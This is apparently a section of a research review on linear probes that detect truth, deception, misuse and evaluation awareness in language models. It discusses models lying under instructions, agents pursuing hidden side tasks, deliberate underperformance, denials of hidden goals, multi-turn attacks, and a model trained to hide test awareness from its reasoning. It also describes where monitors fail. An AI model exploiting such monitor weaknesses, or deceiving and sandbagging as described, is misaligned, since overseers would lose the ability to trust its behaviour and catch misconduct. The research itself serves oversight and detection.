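Truth scores can also change when the context contains no role, instruction or argument. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this with pairs of sentences in which one affects how likely the other is to be true. For instance, if a picture shows four children playing in water, the children are probably wet. A good probe should give the second sentence a higher probability after the first, but an unrelated sentence or random characters in place of the first should not affect that probability.

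For each pair, the researchers divided the effect of the irrelevant text by the effect of the real premise:

error = |p(h; irrelevant text) − p(h)| / |p(h; premise) − p(h)|

Here p(h) is the probe's probability for the second sentence on its own. Suppose it is 0.50, the real premise raises it to 0.80, and an unrelated sentence lowers it to 0.25. The unrelated sentence shifts the probability by 0.25 and the premise shifts it by 0.30, so the error is 0.25 / 0.30, or about 0.83. An ideal probe would have an error of 0.

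In Llama 2 7B, many probes fitted without premises had errors close to 1, meaning that irrelevant text changed their outputs about as much as relevant text did. On school science questions, a logistic regression probe had an error of 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated sentences. It was still right 93% of the time when the real premises were present, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Fitting the probe with premises reduced the errors to 0.52 and 0.58. As with opposite day, including context in the fitting data reduced the effect of irrelevant text but did not eliminate it.

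### How context rotates and stretches the truth direction

A little geometry connects these changes. Let v₀ be the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones in the original context, and let v₁ be the same difference in a new context. If a frozen probe uses v₀ as its direction, the average gap between its scores for true and false statements in the new context is

v₀ · v₁ = ‖v₀‖ ‖v₁‖ cos θ

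where θ is the angle between the two differences. If v₁ is 20% longer than v₀ and θ is 60°, the gap is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 times its original size. At 90° the gap disappears, and beyond 90° the probe reverses. Stretching the difference can make a gap larger or smaller, but only rotation can reverse it.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the angle and the stretching in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They told each model to support or refute a statement, with or without a relevant passage such as a fact-check. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before a false completion from the activation before a true one, then compared the result with and without the passage.

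The angle was near 90° in early layers, fell sharply in the middle layers, and then leveled off or rose again. The angle was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed. In the final layer, the relative magnitude, ‖v₁‖² / ‖v₀‖², ranged from 0.85 to 1.34. In the Llama model, this ratio was significantly above 1 on seven of the eight datasets.

In the two larger models, relevant passages usually rotated the difference more than random text did, by up to 22° when the passage contradicted the model's knowledge. In the two smaller models, relevance mainly affected the magnitude of the difference. On one set of legal texts, however, random words rotated the larger Llama model's vectors about 11° more than the relevant passages did.

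These measurements are probably not specific to truth. The true completion supports the statement if the statement is true and refutes it if the statement is false. Changing a statement's label from true to false would therefore reverse both v₀ and v₁ without changing the angle or the magnitude. Strictly, the two numbers measure how context changes the difference between supporting a statement and refuting it.

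Putting even a short question before a statement can rotate the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared probes fitted on bare statements with probes fitted on the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular in early and middle layers. Adding the question sharply reduced the accuracy of probes fitted on bare statements in some layers, but not all. Low cosine similarity between two probes therefore suggests that one may fail in the other's context, but doesn't prove it.

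Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) give the clearest picture of a full reversal in *Representations in Motion*. They computed truth directions in Llama-3.1-8B under an instruction to be honest and under 156 differently worded instructions to lie. The honest and lying directions began roughly parallel, became perpendicular in the middle layers and ended up nearly opposite. A newly trained linear classifier could still separate true from false statements under the lying instructions. The same rotation appeared when the model had to agree with a user's mistaken opinion and when it had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint. The viewpoint task doesn't involve lying, so the rotation may be a general way of turning a stored fact into a different answer.

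Yang and colleagues also copied the average outputs of selected attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. Copying from a few heads in the middle layers produced most of the change in the answer, and the rotation grew with it. Copying from random heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the lying and the rotation share a cause, but they don't claim that the rotation makes the model lie.

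In this account the model retrieves the fact first and transforms it later, so a probe on an earlier layer might avoid the reversal. The results from Jayabahu's game fit this account, because several ally-fitted probes that reversed in the last layer were perfect on rival trials in earlier layers. But using an earlier layer wouldn't solve the problem in the conversations about consciousness and chakras, because the factuality direction was already reversed in the first layers where Lampinen and colleagues could reliably read it.

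## Detecting deception and misuse in unfamiliar conversations

Developers who want to catch a model lying can train a probe to detect deception instead of truth. The probe has to work in conversations outside its training data, where the roles, instructions and length may all be new.

### Training a deception probe

Many later studies start from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, published in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to train one like it:

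1. Take a simple factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth."
2. Insert it as the model's reply twice, once after a system prompt telling the model to pretend to be honest and once after one telling it to pretend to be deceptive.
3. Record the activations at every token of the reply except the last five.
4. Fit a logistic regression that tells from these activations which system prompt came first.

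Leaving out the last five tokens stops the probe from learning whether the statement is true, because a sentence that begins "The blue whale is the" could still turn out true or false.

The reply is identical in both versions, so the probe can learn to distinguish them only from the context. It still did well on kinds of deception it had not been trained on, such as models concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test. Jayabahu reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for such cases.

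*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that how well probes detect deception depends on the type of conversation. The best probe trained on instruction pairs reached 0.992 on a test set where honest and deceptive cases had identical replies and differed only in the system prompt. On role-playing scenarios, where the deception was in the reply itself, the best probe reached 0.706. Apollo's probe had scored 0.964 on those scenarios in Llama 3.3 70B, so part of the gap may come from model size.

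### Two thousand probes

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the system prompts, factual statements, layer and choice of tokens. They then calculated how much of the variance in the probes' scores each of these factors explained. The system prompts explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the system prompts explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They tried only three layers in Gemma, and the layer might have explained more of the variance if they had tried a wider range.

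The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, but the training data doesn't distinguish that intention from the instruction that produces it. That matters in one of their examples, where a system prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. A probe trained with Apollo's system prompts flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while one trained with prompts about outright lies did not. They suggest that the first probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

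Apollo's prompts averaged an AUROC of 0.689 on ten sets of honest and deceptive replies. The team had a language model write 57 other pairs of prompts, 16 of them aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. They looked for improvements in two ways.

The first approach was to find one better probe to use on every test set. They picked the probe that did best on average on 150 labeled examples set aside from three of the test sets. It scored 0.721 across the ten sets, a gain of 0.032. The second approach was to match probes to types of deception. They ran all the targeted probes on each test set and kept the best result, which gave an average of 0.797, a gain of 0.108.

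The gain of 0.108 is an upper bound because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the test data. Even if 16 probes were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the highest score would beat the average. Almost a third of the gain comes from a single test set, in which models under pressure contradict facts they can otherwise state correctly. On that set, the AUROC rose from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.697.

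Two checks suggest that the matching isn't only luck. The probe that did best on half of a test set was also the best of the 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The researchers also generated new examples of each of the 16 types of deception. The probe written for a type beat Apollo's prompts for 12 of the types but was among the top three for only 8. Knowing the type of deception in advance therefore helps, but it doesn't reliably identify the best probe.

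The activations did contain the missing information, since probes trained directly on each test set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B. Their probe, trained on role-playing scenarios, scored 0.706 on a test about insider trading and 0.606 on one about deliberate underperformance. Restricting it to about 15 principal components of the training activations raised these scores to 0.929 and 0.832, although its weights were still learned from the role-playing data.

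This result is also an upper bound, because the researchers chose the components by trying them on labeled examples from the new tests. When a language model chose components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without any data from the new tests, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662.

### Eight lie detectors and fifteen characters

Von Klinski and colleagues, whose repaired truth probe appeared in the previous section, also stress-tested eight earlier probes. Their dataset contains 8,916 answers. The models played 15 characters, some contemporary, such as an astrologer, and others fictional, such as a Party member from *1984*, or historical, such as a believer in the phlogiston theory of fire. Each character has about 100 yes/no questions on which its beliefs conflict with the facts. Each model answered every question once as an ordinary assistant and once in character. The researchers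 count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the ordinary assistant's answer, so a model faithfully playing a flat-earther is lying by their definition.

Most of the earlier probes seemed to do well on these answers. But every true answer came after the assistant's system prompt and every false one after a character's, so a probe could succeed just by detecting which prompt was used. Placing both answers after the character's prompt removes this difference.

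The researchers also built three tests in which truth conflicts with another property that a probe might have learned instead. In the likelihood test, the prompt contains wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, which makes another wrong answer more likely than the right one. In the belief test, the model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but is not told to state it. The compliance test is the one with square and round brackets from the previous section. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

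| Training data for the probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements outside a chat | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Apollo's honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Similar instructions, direction found by principal components | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
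| Apollo's role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
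| The researchers' repaired probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The score of the probe trained on Apollo's instructions fell from 0.862 to below chance when the system prompt no longer revealed the answer. The score of the probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt barely changed, which makes sense because the prompt didn't reveal the answer in its training data either. But training data can't fully explain the difference, since a probe fitted to very similar instructions by another method still scored 0.824.

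Nearly all the earlier probes came close to reversing on the compliance test. The repaired probe passed all three special tests, but an undiscovered misleading cue probably remains. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

### Persona coordinates

Role-play might also supply better training data. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had a model answer the same questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character to get one vector per character. The difference between the two groups' mean vectors is a direction d that can score replies without training on examples of lies. They also found the top three principal components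 of the character vectors and trained ordinary probes on each activation's coordinates along those components, instead of on the thousands of numbers in the full activation. Restricting a probe to differences between characters is meant to give it less opportunity to learn accidental features of its training set.

In Llama 3.2 3B, these restricted probes did better than ordinary ones on most pairs of datasets when trained on one and tested on the other, although some did worse when trained and tested on the same dataset. Results were broadly similar in a model with 8 billion parameters.

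The advantage did not carry over to a larger model. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the characters for Llama 3.3 70B, trained probes on one dataset at a time and tested them on the others. Ordinary probes averaged an AUROC of 0.732, and those restricted to three components averaged 0.639. The simple direction d did better, at 0.832. Adding ten characters, four of whom falsely deny knowing things, raised its AUROC to 0.916. The expanded direction also beat ordinary probes on Mistral and Gemma models but did worse on Qwen.

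It is less clear that the new characters were the right ones, because about one in six random expansions of a random set of characters gained as much on a related measure of performance.

In one kind of lie the researchers studied, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although tests show that it knows. The direction built only from the new characters flagged 88% of these lies, but it also flagged 95% of honest denials, so it mostly detected the wording of a denial. When every reply was the same sentence, "I do not know the answer", the three main persona directions scored 0.71 to 0.72. Random directions often score well on this set by chance, and the top 2.5% scored at least 0.733.

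To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues inserted the same denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, then took the difference between the two groups' average activations. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies in Llama. It also beat the random directions in Mistral and, narrowly, in Qwen, but not in a small test on Gemma. The lies and the honest denials still answered different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the questions.

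A probe can also rank replies well but fail to flag the lies. A conventional probe in Llama ranked the false denials above honest answers with an AUROC of 0.936. But the researchers had set its threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, and at that threshold it caught none of the 139 lies.

### More kinds of deception in the training data

Natarajan and colleagues recommend a separate probe for each threat, but one probe may be enough if its training set is broader. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, ranging from chats that contain a false answer to transcripts in which agents misreport what their tools returned. They trained several probes on these transcripts, including a small transformer that reads many tokens and six layers at once.

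To score a transcript, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and run the probe on both possible answers. The score is the difference:

score = s("No") − s("Yes")

Like the factuality margin in the previous section, this difference stays the same if a context raises both scores equally, but it can still reverse.

The main test used agents that had secret instructions to carry out a second task alongside the user's. The strongest probe identified the steps that served the secret task with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language-model monitor that saw only the agent's actions. The harmless examples included earlier steps from the same episodes, so a probe couldn't get a perfect score just by detecting the secret instructions. Performance improved as the training set grew.

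In a harder test, two models gave the same denial of having a hidden goal, but only one was lying. A probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. These results make a general detector look much more feasible than the earlier linear probes did. However, in a second set of agent tasks, the researchers still had to tailor the question by asking specifically about "a hidden side task", because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long episodes.

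### From short prompts to a million tokens

Misuse probes detect harmful requests from users, and the length of the input can matter as much as its content. Kramár and colleagues trained probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on short prompts, then tested them on very long prompts made by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

A probe gives a score to each token, and something has to combine those scores. The simplest choice is the average:

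f = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Suppose a harmful request has 500 tokens that score 4 each, and every other token scores −1. With 100 other tokens, the prompt's average score is 3.2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.997, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful request.

Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless 1,000-token prompt triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a harmless 900,000-token prompt does so 59% of the time.

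An attention probe lets the tokens determine their own weights. It first passes each activation through a small neural network to get yⱼ. With a learned query vector q and value vector v, it then computes

f = Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)(v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)

and adds up the results from several such heads. This is still an average, so it can still be diluted. If q · y is 5 for each of the 500 harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, the harmful tokens get 99.9% of the weight in the 600-token prompt but only 7.6% in the long one.

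Kramár and colleagues propose two replacements. MultiMax keeps the highest value for each head h and adds them up:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

The other design, which they selected for further experiments, computes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest:

f = maxₜ [ Σⱼ αⱼ(v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ αⱼ ], with j running from t − 9 to t

Here αⱼ is the attention weight of token j. Text outside a window can't dilute that window's average, and one odd token usually has less effect than it would on a plain maximum. The table shows error rates on long prompts and on conversations with several turns.

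| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Highest moving average of linear scores | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 30.50% | 3.28% |
| Ten-token windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
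| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 4.92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 19.67% |

The ten-token windows cut missed attacks in long prompts from 87.88% to 3.03%, but caused about one false alarm per 80 harmless prompts. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better, so that probe could handle them. But training on long prompts was 22 times as expensive, because activations for so many tokens don't fit in the processors' memory.

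### Conversations that turn harmful gradually

The new designs helped much less with conversations. The multi-turn attacks begin with innocent or ambiguous questions and become openly malicious over several turns. The probe with ten-token windows still missed 26.25% of them, even though its training data included multi-turn attacks. It did better than the attention probe, which can draw on the whole conversation, so the short windows are probably not the main problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text, missed about half as many but flagged more harmless conversations.

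The harmless conversations also discussed cybersecurity, which makes them a hard test. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 61 of them, so small differences in that column mean little. Each probe used a single threshold for every kind of input, so the high error rate on conversations could come partly from a shift in scores, which a separate threshold for conversations would fix.

Using a language model only when the probe's score is inconclusive takes less compute than running one on every request. The system allows a request if its probe score is below a lower threshold, acts against it if the score is above an upper threshold, and otherwise passes it to the language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large.

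A newer design, the recurrent probe, updates a small internal state at every token, so each score can reflect both the current token and the conversation before it. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained one for a model from their company, Reflection AI. The training labels mark individual requests and actions, so the probe can learn to raise its score at a harmful request and lower it again when the model refuses.

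The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in held-out transcripts while flagging 5.44% of harmless transcripts. Its accuracy still declined as the preceding text grew longer, as did the accuracy of other probes and of language models reading the text. The longer transcripts also had different content, so length may not be the only cause.

The false-alarm rate depended heavily on the type of transcript. A threshold chosen to flag 5% of a difficult set of harmless transcripts flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, some of them a million tokens long. An attention probe flagged 1.62% of these sessions.

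### A frozen probe that kept its advantage

Some probes still work in a new context without special training. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) studied models that lose track of information in the prompt. Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words, then adds distracting text and a question about which action goes with one of the nouns. Models often named the wrong action even when a linear probe could recover the right one from their activations.

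The researchers used this disagreement to predict mistakes. If the probe picks an action with confidence p, the score is

c = p if the model gives the same answer, and c = −p if it doesn't

They fitted a probe once for each of six models, froze it, and compared this score with the model's own confidence. On familiar prompts, the score's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was higher by an average of 0.12. They then changed the nouns and actions, the style of the distracting text, or its amount. The frozen probe kept an advantage in all six models under each change, averaging 0.10. When they combined two changes, it kept an advantage in five models but did worse than the model's confidence in OLMoE-1B-7B, where its advantage had been smallest to begin with.

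The probe could have become less accurate and still outperformed the model's confidence, since confidence may have become less reliable too. The changes were also mild compared with a new role or instruction, because the probe always had to find the same relationship, an action paired with a noun.

In another experiment, a later instruction in the prompt replaced the original pairing. When Pythia-1.4B then answered wrongly, a probe identified the right answer only slightly more often than chance. Stating the replacement rule in the prompt didn't fix the model's errors.

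## Measuring whether a model recognizes that it is being tested

A change of context can spoil a probe, but some researchers want a probe to detect the context itself, by showing whether a model takes its situation for a test or for real use. Developers rely on safety tests when they decide whether to release a model, and the results mean little if the model recognizes the test and behaves better than usual. Asking the model whether it is being tested suggests to it that it is, a problem that a probe seems to avoid.

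### The usual recipe

Most later studies follow Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Researchers apply the difference-of-means method to prompts framed as tests and prompts framed as real use:

d = (average activation, test framing) − (average activation, real-use framing)

To score the model, they check how well d separates 400 other prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half of them artificial multiple-choice questions and half requests from real users. The usual summary is

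model's score = the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer

The bars show how far each AUROC is from 0.5, whether above or below, so AUROCs of 0.2 and 0.8 both score 0.3. A direction that ranks every real request as more test-like than every test question gets the maximum score of 0.5, even though the same reversal would ruin a truth probe.

Nguyen and colleagues tried six training sets on Llama 3.3 70B and got AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829. Their preferred set has about 200 questions, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each presented once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, instead of under two framings. It reached 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for prompt length alone.

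Two studies then used such scores to compare test awareness across model sizes. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues found that scores rose with size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters (*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, 2025). Manek found the opposite in Gemma 2, where the AUROC fell from 0.756 in the smallest model to 0.586 in the largest, and found no steady trend across six Qwen 2.5 models (*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, 2026).

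### Thirty-six framings of the same text

The recipe doesn't specify how to word the framings. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six test framings and six real-use framings, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same task texts inside each. Any difference between the resulting directions therefore comes from the framing.

The table shows three of the pairs in four Qwen2.5 models. All three use the same test framing, which describes a trial monitored by human supervisors. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

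| Real-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent halfway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude that awareness grows with model size if they chose the first framing, but that it shrinks if they chose the third. Over all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

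A correlation over four models can easily be noise, so Noël randomly split the scoring prompts in half and computed each pair's trend on both halves. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.776, or an estimated 0.874 for the full set of prompts. This rules out the choice of scoring prompts as the main cause of the trends, but it doesn't show that they would hold for four other models. The correlations again had mixed signs, with 67% positive across six Qwen3 models and 83% positive across four OLMo-2 models.

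Noël also attributes the disagreement between the two earlier studies to framing. This is harder to accept, because Noël's experiment shows that framing can produce either sign, but not that it did so in these two studies. Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek both appear to have built their directions from the same yes/no questions by Nguyen and colleagues, but they tested different models and may have formatted the prompts differently. Chaudhary and colleagues found that changing only the chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is, substantially changed one model's score.

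The directions also depend on the framing. Across ten models, two directions built from the same pair of framings, each on a different half of the task texts, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs of framings had a similarity of only 0.37, though this still shows some overlap. Noël estimates that 27.3% of the variance in the directions is common to all the framings, 39.9% is specific to the test framing, and 31.5% is specific to the real-use framing.

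### How much of the score belongs to the model

To measure the damage, Noël borrows generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests whose results depend on how they are given. It divides the variance in a set of scores into components, one for each source. Here are two invented cases, each with two models and two framings:

| Case | Model | Framing 1 | Framing 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
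| Stable difference | A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| | B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Interaction | A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| | B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

In the stable case, A beats B by 0.10 under every framing, and the variance comes equally from the models and the framings. In the interaction case, neither the models nor the framings differ on average, and all of the variance comes from how each model responds to each framing.

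The Qwen2.5 results are close to the interaction case. Differences between models made up only 0.8% of the variance. The smallest model had the highest score under 11 framing pairs, and the largest model did under 14. The wording of the training prompts had a large effect, as with deception probes, where system prompts explained most of the variance, but here it also changed which model scored highest.

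The reliability coefficient is the share of the variance in measured differences between models that reflects stable differences:

reliability = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance between models, F is the interaction between models and framings, I is the interaction between models and test items, and R is the remaining variance. The researcher averages over k pairs of framings and n blocks of items. The formula leaves out any framing effect that raises every model's score equally, because it doesn't change the differences between models.

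If we set M to 1, Noël's results imply that F is about 46, I about 3.4 and R about 5. That gives:

| Pairs of framings | Blocks of items | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 46 + 3.4 + 5) = 0.018 |
| 1 | unlimited | 1 / (1 + 46) = 0.021 |
| unlimited | 4 | 1 / (1 + 3.4/4) = 0.54 |

Adding items barely helps because it shrinks only the terms divided by n, which don't include the 46. Adding framings does shrink the 46, but with four blocks of items, no number of framings would bring these four models to 0.80, a common standard. Noël estimates that about nine framings would be enough if models really differed as much as the published scores suggest.

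These figures shouldn't be applied to other models, because they come from four models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the largest model in the follow-up experiments had 32 billion. In OLMo-2, the models accounted for 13.1% of the variance, and the reliability with one pair of framings was 0.263. F also depends on how varied the framings are, and Noël designed these 36 instead of sampling ones that researchers had written. A team that always used similar framings would find a smaller F, but its ranking of models might hold only for framings of that kind.

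The analysis involves hidden choices besides framing. Noël wrote 12 versions of it, all consistent with the published descriptions, which differed in details such as which layers and tokens to include. The choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single component. At one point, changing the invisible characters that end each line reversed the sign of one of Noël's main results.

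### What the scoring prompts give away

A simple classifier that only counted words could tell the test questions from the real requests among the 400 scoring prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Words like "choices" and "would" pointed to a test, while "write" and "message" pointed to a real request. A direction could therefore score well by tracking wording. Nguyen and colleagues had checked prompt length and special characters, but neither check would reveal a difference in vocabulary. The classifier's score isn't directly comparable to the probes' scores, because the classifier learned from labeled examples of these prompts and the probes didn't.

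To see how high a meaningless direction could score, Noël took Manek's released question pairs and randomly swapped which answer counted as the test side. The resulting directions carry no consistent information about testing, but they reached 70% to 116% of the published scores for four Qwen2.5 models, depending on the model and the prompt format. The two kinds of prompt differ in so many ways that almost any direction separates them slightly, and choosing the best layer while ignoring the sign raises that slight separation to a respectable score. Nguyen and colleagues tested their random directions at a single fixed layer, so those directions could not benefit from this selection.

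Chaudhary and colleagues' finding held up better. After Noël subtracted what choosing the best of many layers would yield by chance, the correlation with model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël couldn't run the stronger check with swapped labels on those models.

### Separating tests from test format

Benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, have a recognizable format, such as a question with four lettered options. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varies a prompt's purpose (test or real request) separately from its format. Devbunova took benchmark questions from three well-known tests and real requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. A language model rewrote some of the requests in benchmark format. For tests without that format, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from a test of conversational reasoning.

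Devbunova trained one probe on Llama-3.1-8B in the standard way, to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary requests, and another on all four groups of prompts. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
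| Real requests in ordinary form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned the format. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe wasn't simply reacting to formal language.

Training the second probe on all four groups removed its dependence on format but didn't produce a general detector of tests. Its training and test prompts came from the same four sources, so it could have learned to recognize the sources. A conversational opening line also gives a model little reason to suspect a test, so it isn't clear that a good probe should flag it. Both probes classified every prompt in AdvBench and HarmBench as real use, although researchers wrote these collections of harmful requests to test models.

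### Matched prompts

Format is less of a worry if the prompts that define the direction differ only in what they say about testing. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of such prompts. One prompt in each pair says that the model is talking to a real user, and the other says that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They studied six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, most much larger than those in Noël's main analysis. In every model, the direction at its best layer separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7, and random directions did worse.

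This is the best evidence here that a direction defined by the idea of testing carries over to prompts that don't mention testing. Matching the pairs keeps format differences out of the direction, but the scores can still reflect differences in topic, style and length between the real chats and the benchmark questions. The study used only one set of pairs, so we can't tell how much the result depends on their wording.

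Heidari and colleagues then looked for signs of awareness in what the models wrote. They collected three answers to each of 1,000 benchmark questions, and a judge model rated each answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing behavior because of the test). At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. The correlation between a prompt's probe score and the judge's rating never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, about the same as for random directions. But with so few answers above 0, a high correlation would have been hard to reach even with a good probe.

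Adding the direction to the activations had a clearer effect. Pushing them toward the test side raised the average rating by about 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points in three models, while a fourth responded irregularly. In the Olmo models, whose developers released copies from several stages of training, the direction already separated tests from real chats before chat training. The separation improved after the first stage of chat training and changed little afterward.

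### A model that marks the tests it recognizes

The labels in all these studies record whether a prompt came from a test, not whether the model recognized it as one. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model that supplies the missing label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that print the symbol § whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training stopped the model from discussing tests in its reasoning, but it still printed the symbol in its answers.

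How often the symbol appears depends strongly on what the model is told. On HarmBench, it appeared in 5.0% of answers when the system prompt only identified the model as a member of that family, in 94.3% when the prompt added that this was an evaluation, and in none when the prompt stated that this was not an evaluation.

Donnelly and colleagues then fitted ten probes to the original Qwen model and tested whether they could predict the symbol. The direction from the same 16 matched pairs had an AUROC of 0.48 on real chats, and 0.49 and 0.44 on two sets of prompts built to study test awareness. It reached 0.93 on a set of reasoning puzzles, but the first word of those prompts alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The best of the ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across the four sets.

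The matched-pair direction failed to predict the symbol, but steering with it changed how often the symbol appeared. On HarmBench, pushing activations toward the test side raised the symbol's rate from 5.0% to 40.8%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 0.2%. Successful steering is therefore poor evidence that the same direction can be used to read how the model has classified a particular prompt.

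The symbol is an imperfect label too. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to a multiple-choice exam but only 5.0% of answers on HarmBench, though both are tests. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model remarked that a question looked like a test item, but not where that model suspected someone of testing its safety. A probe that detected suspicion of safety testing would therefore score poorly against this label. The extra training may also have changed the directions that the probes read.

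### Comparing tests with real usage records

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, instead drew its comparison data from records of its own staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) summarized the task in each record and ran the same tasks again in a simulation, where another model played the user and produced the tools' output. They also used the simulation for scenarios in which a model could sabotage safety research.

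Comparing real records with simulated versions of the same tasks helps show why a model recognizes a test. If the model can tell them apart, something about the simulated environment is unrealistic. If it recognizes only the sabotage scenarios as tests, the cue is in the task itself.

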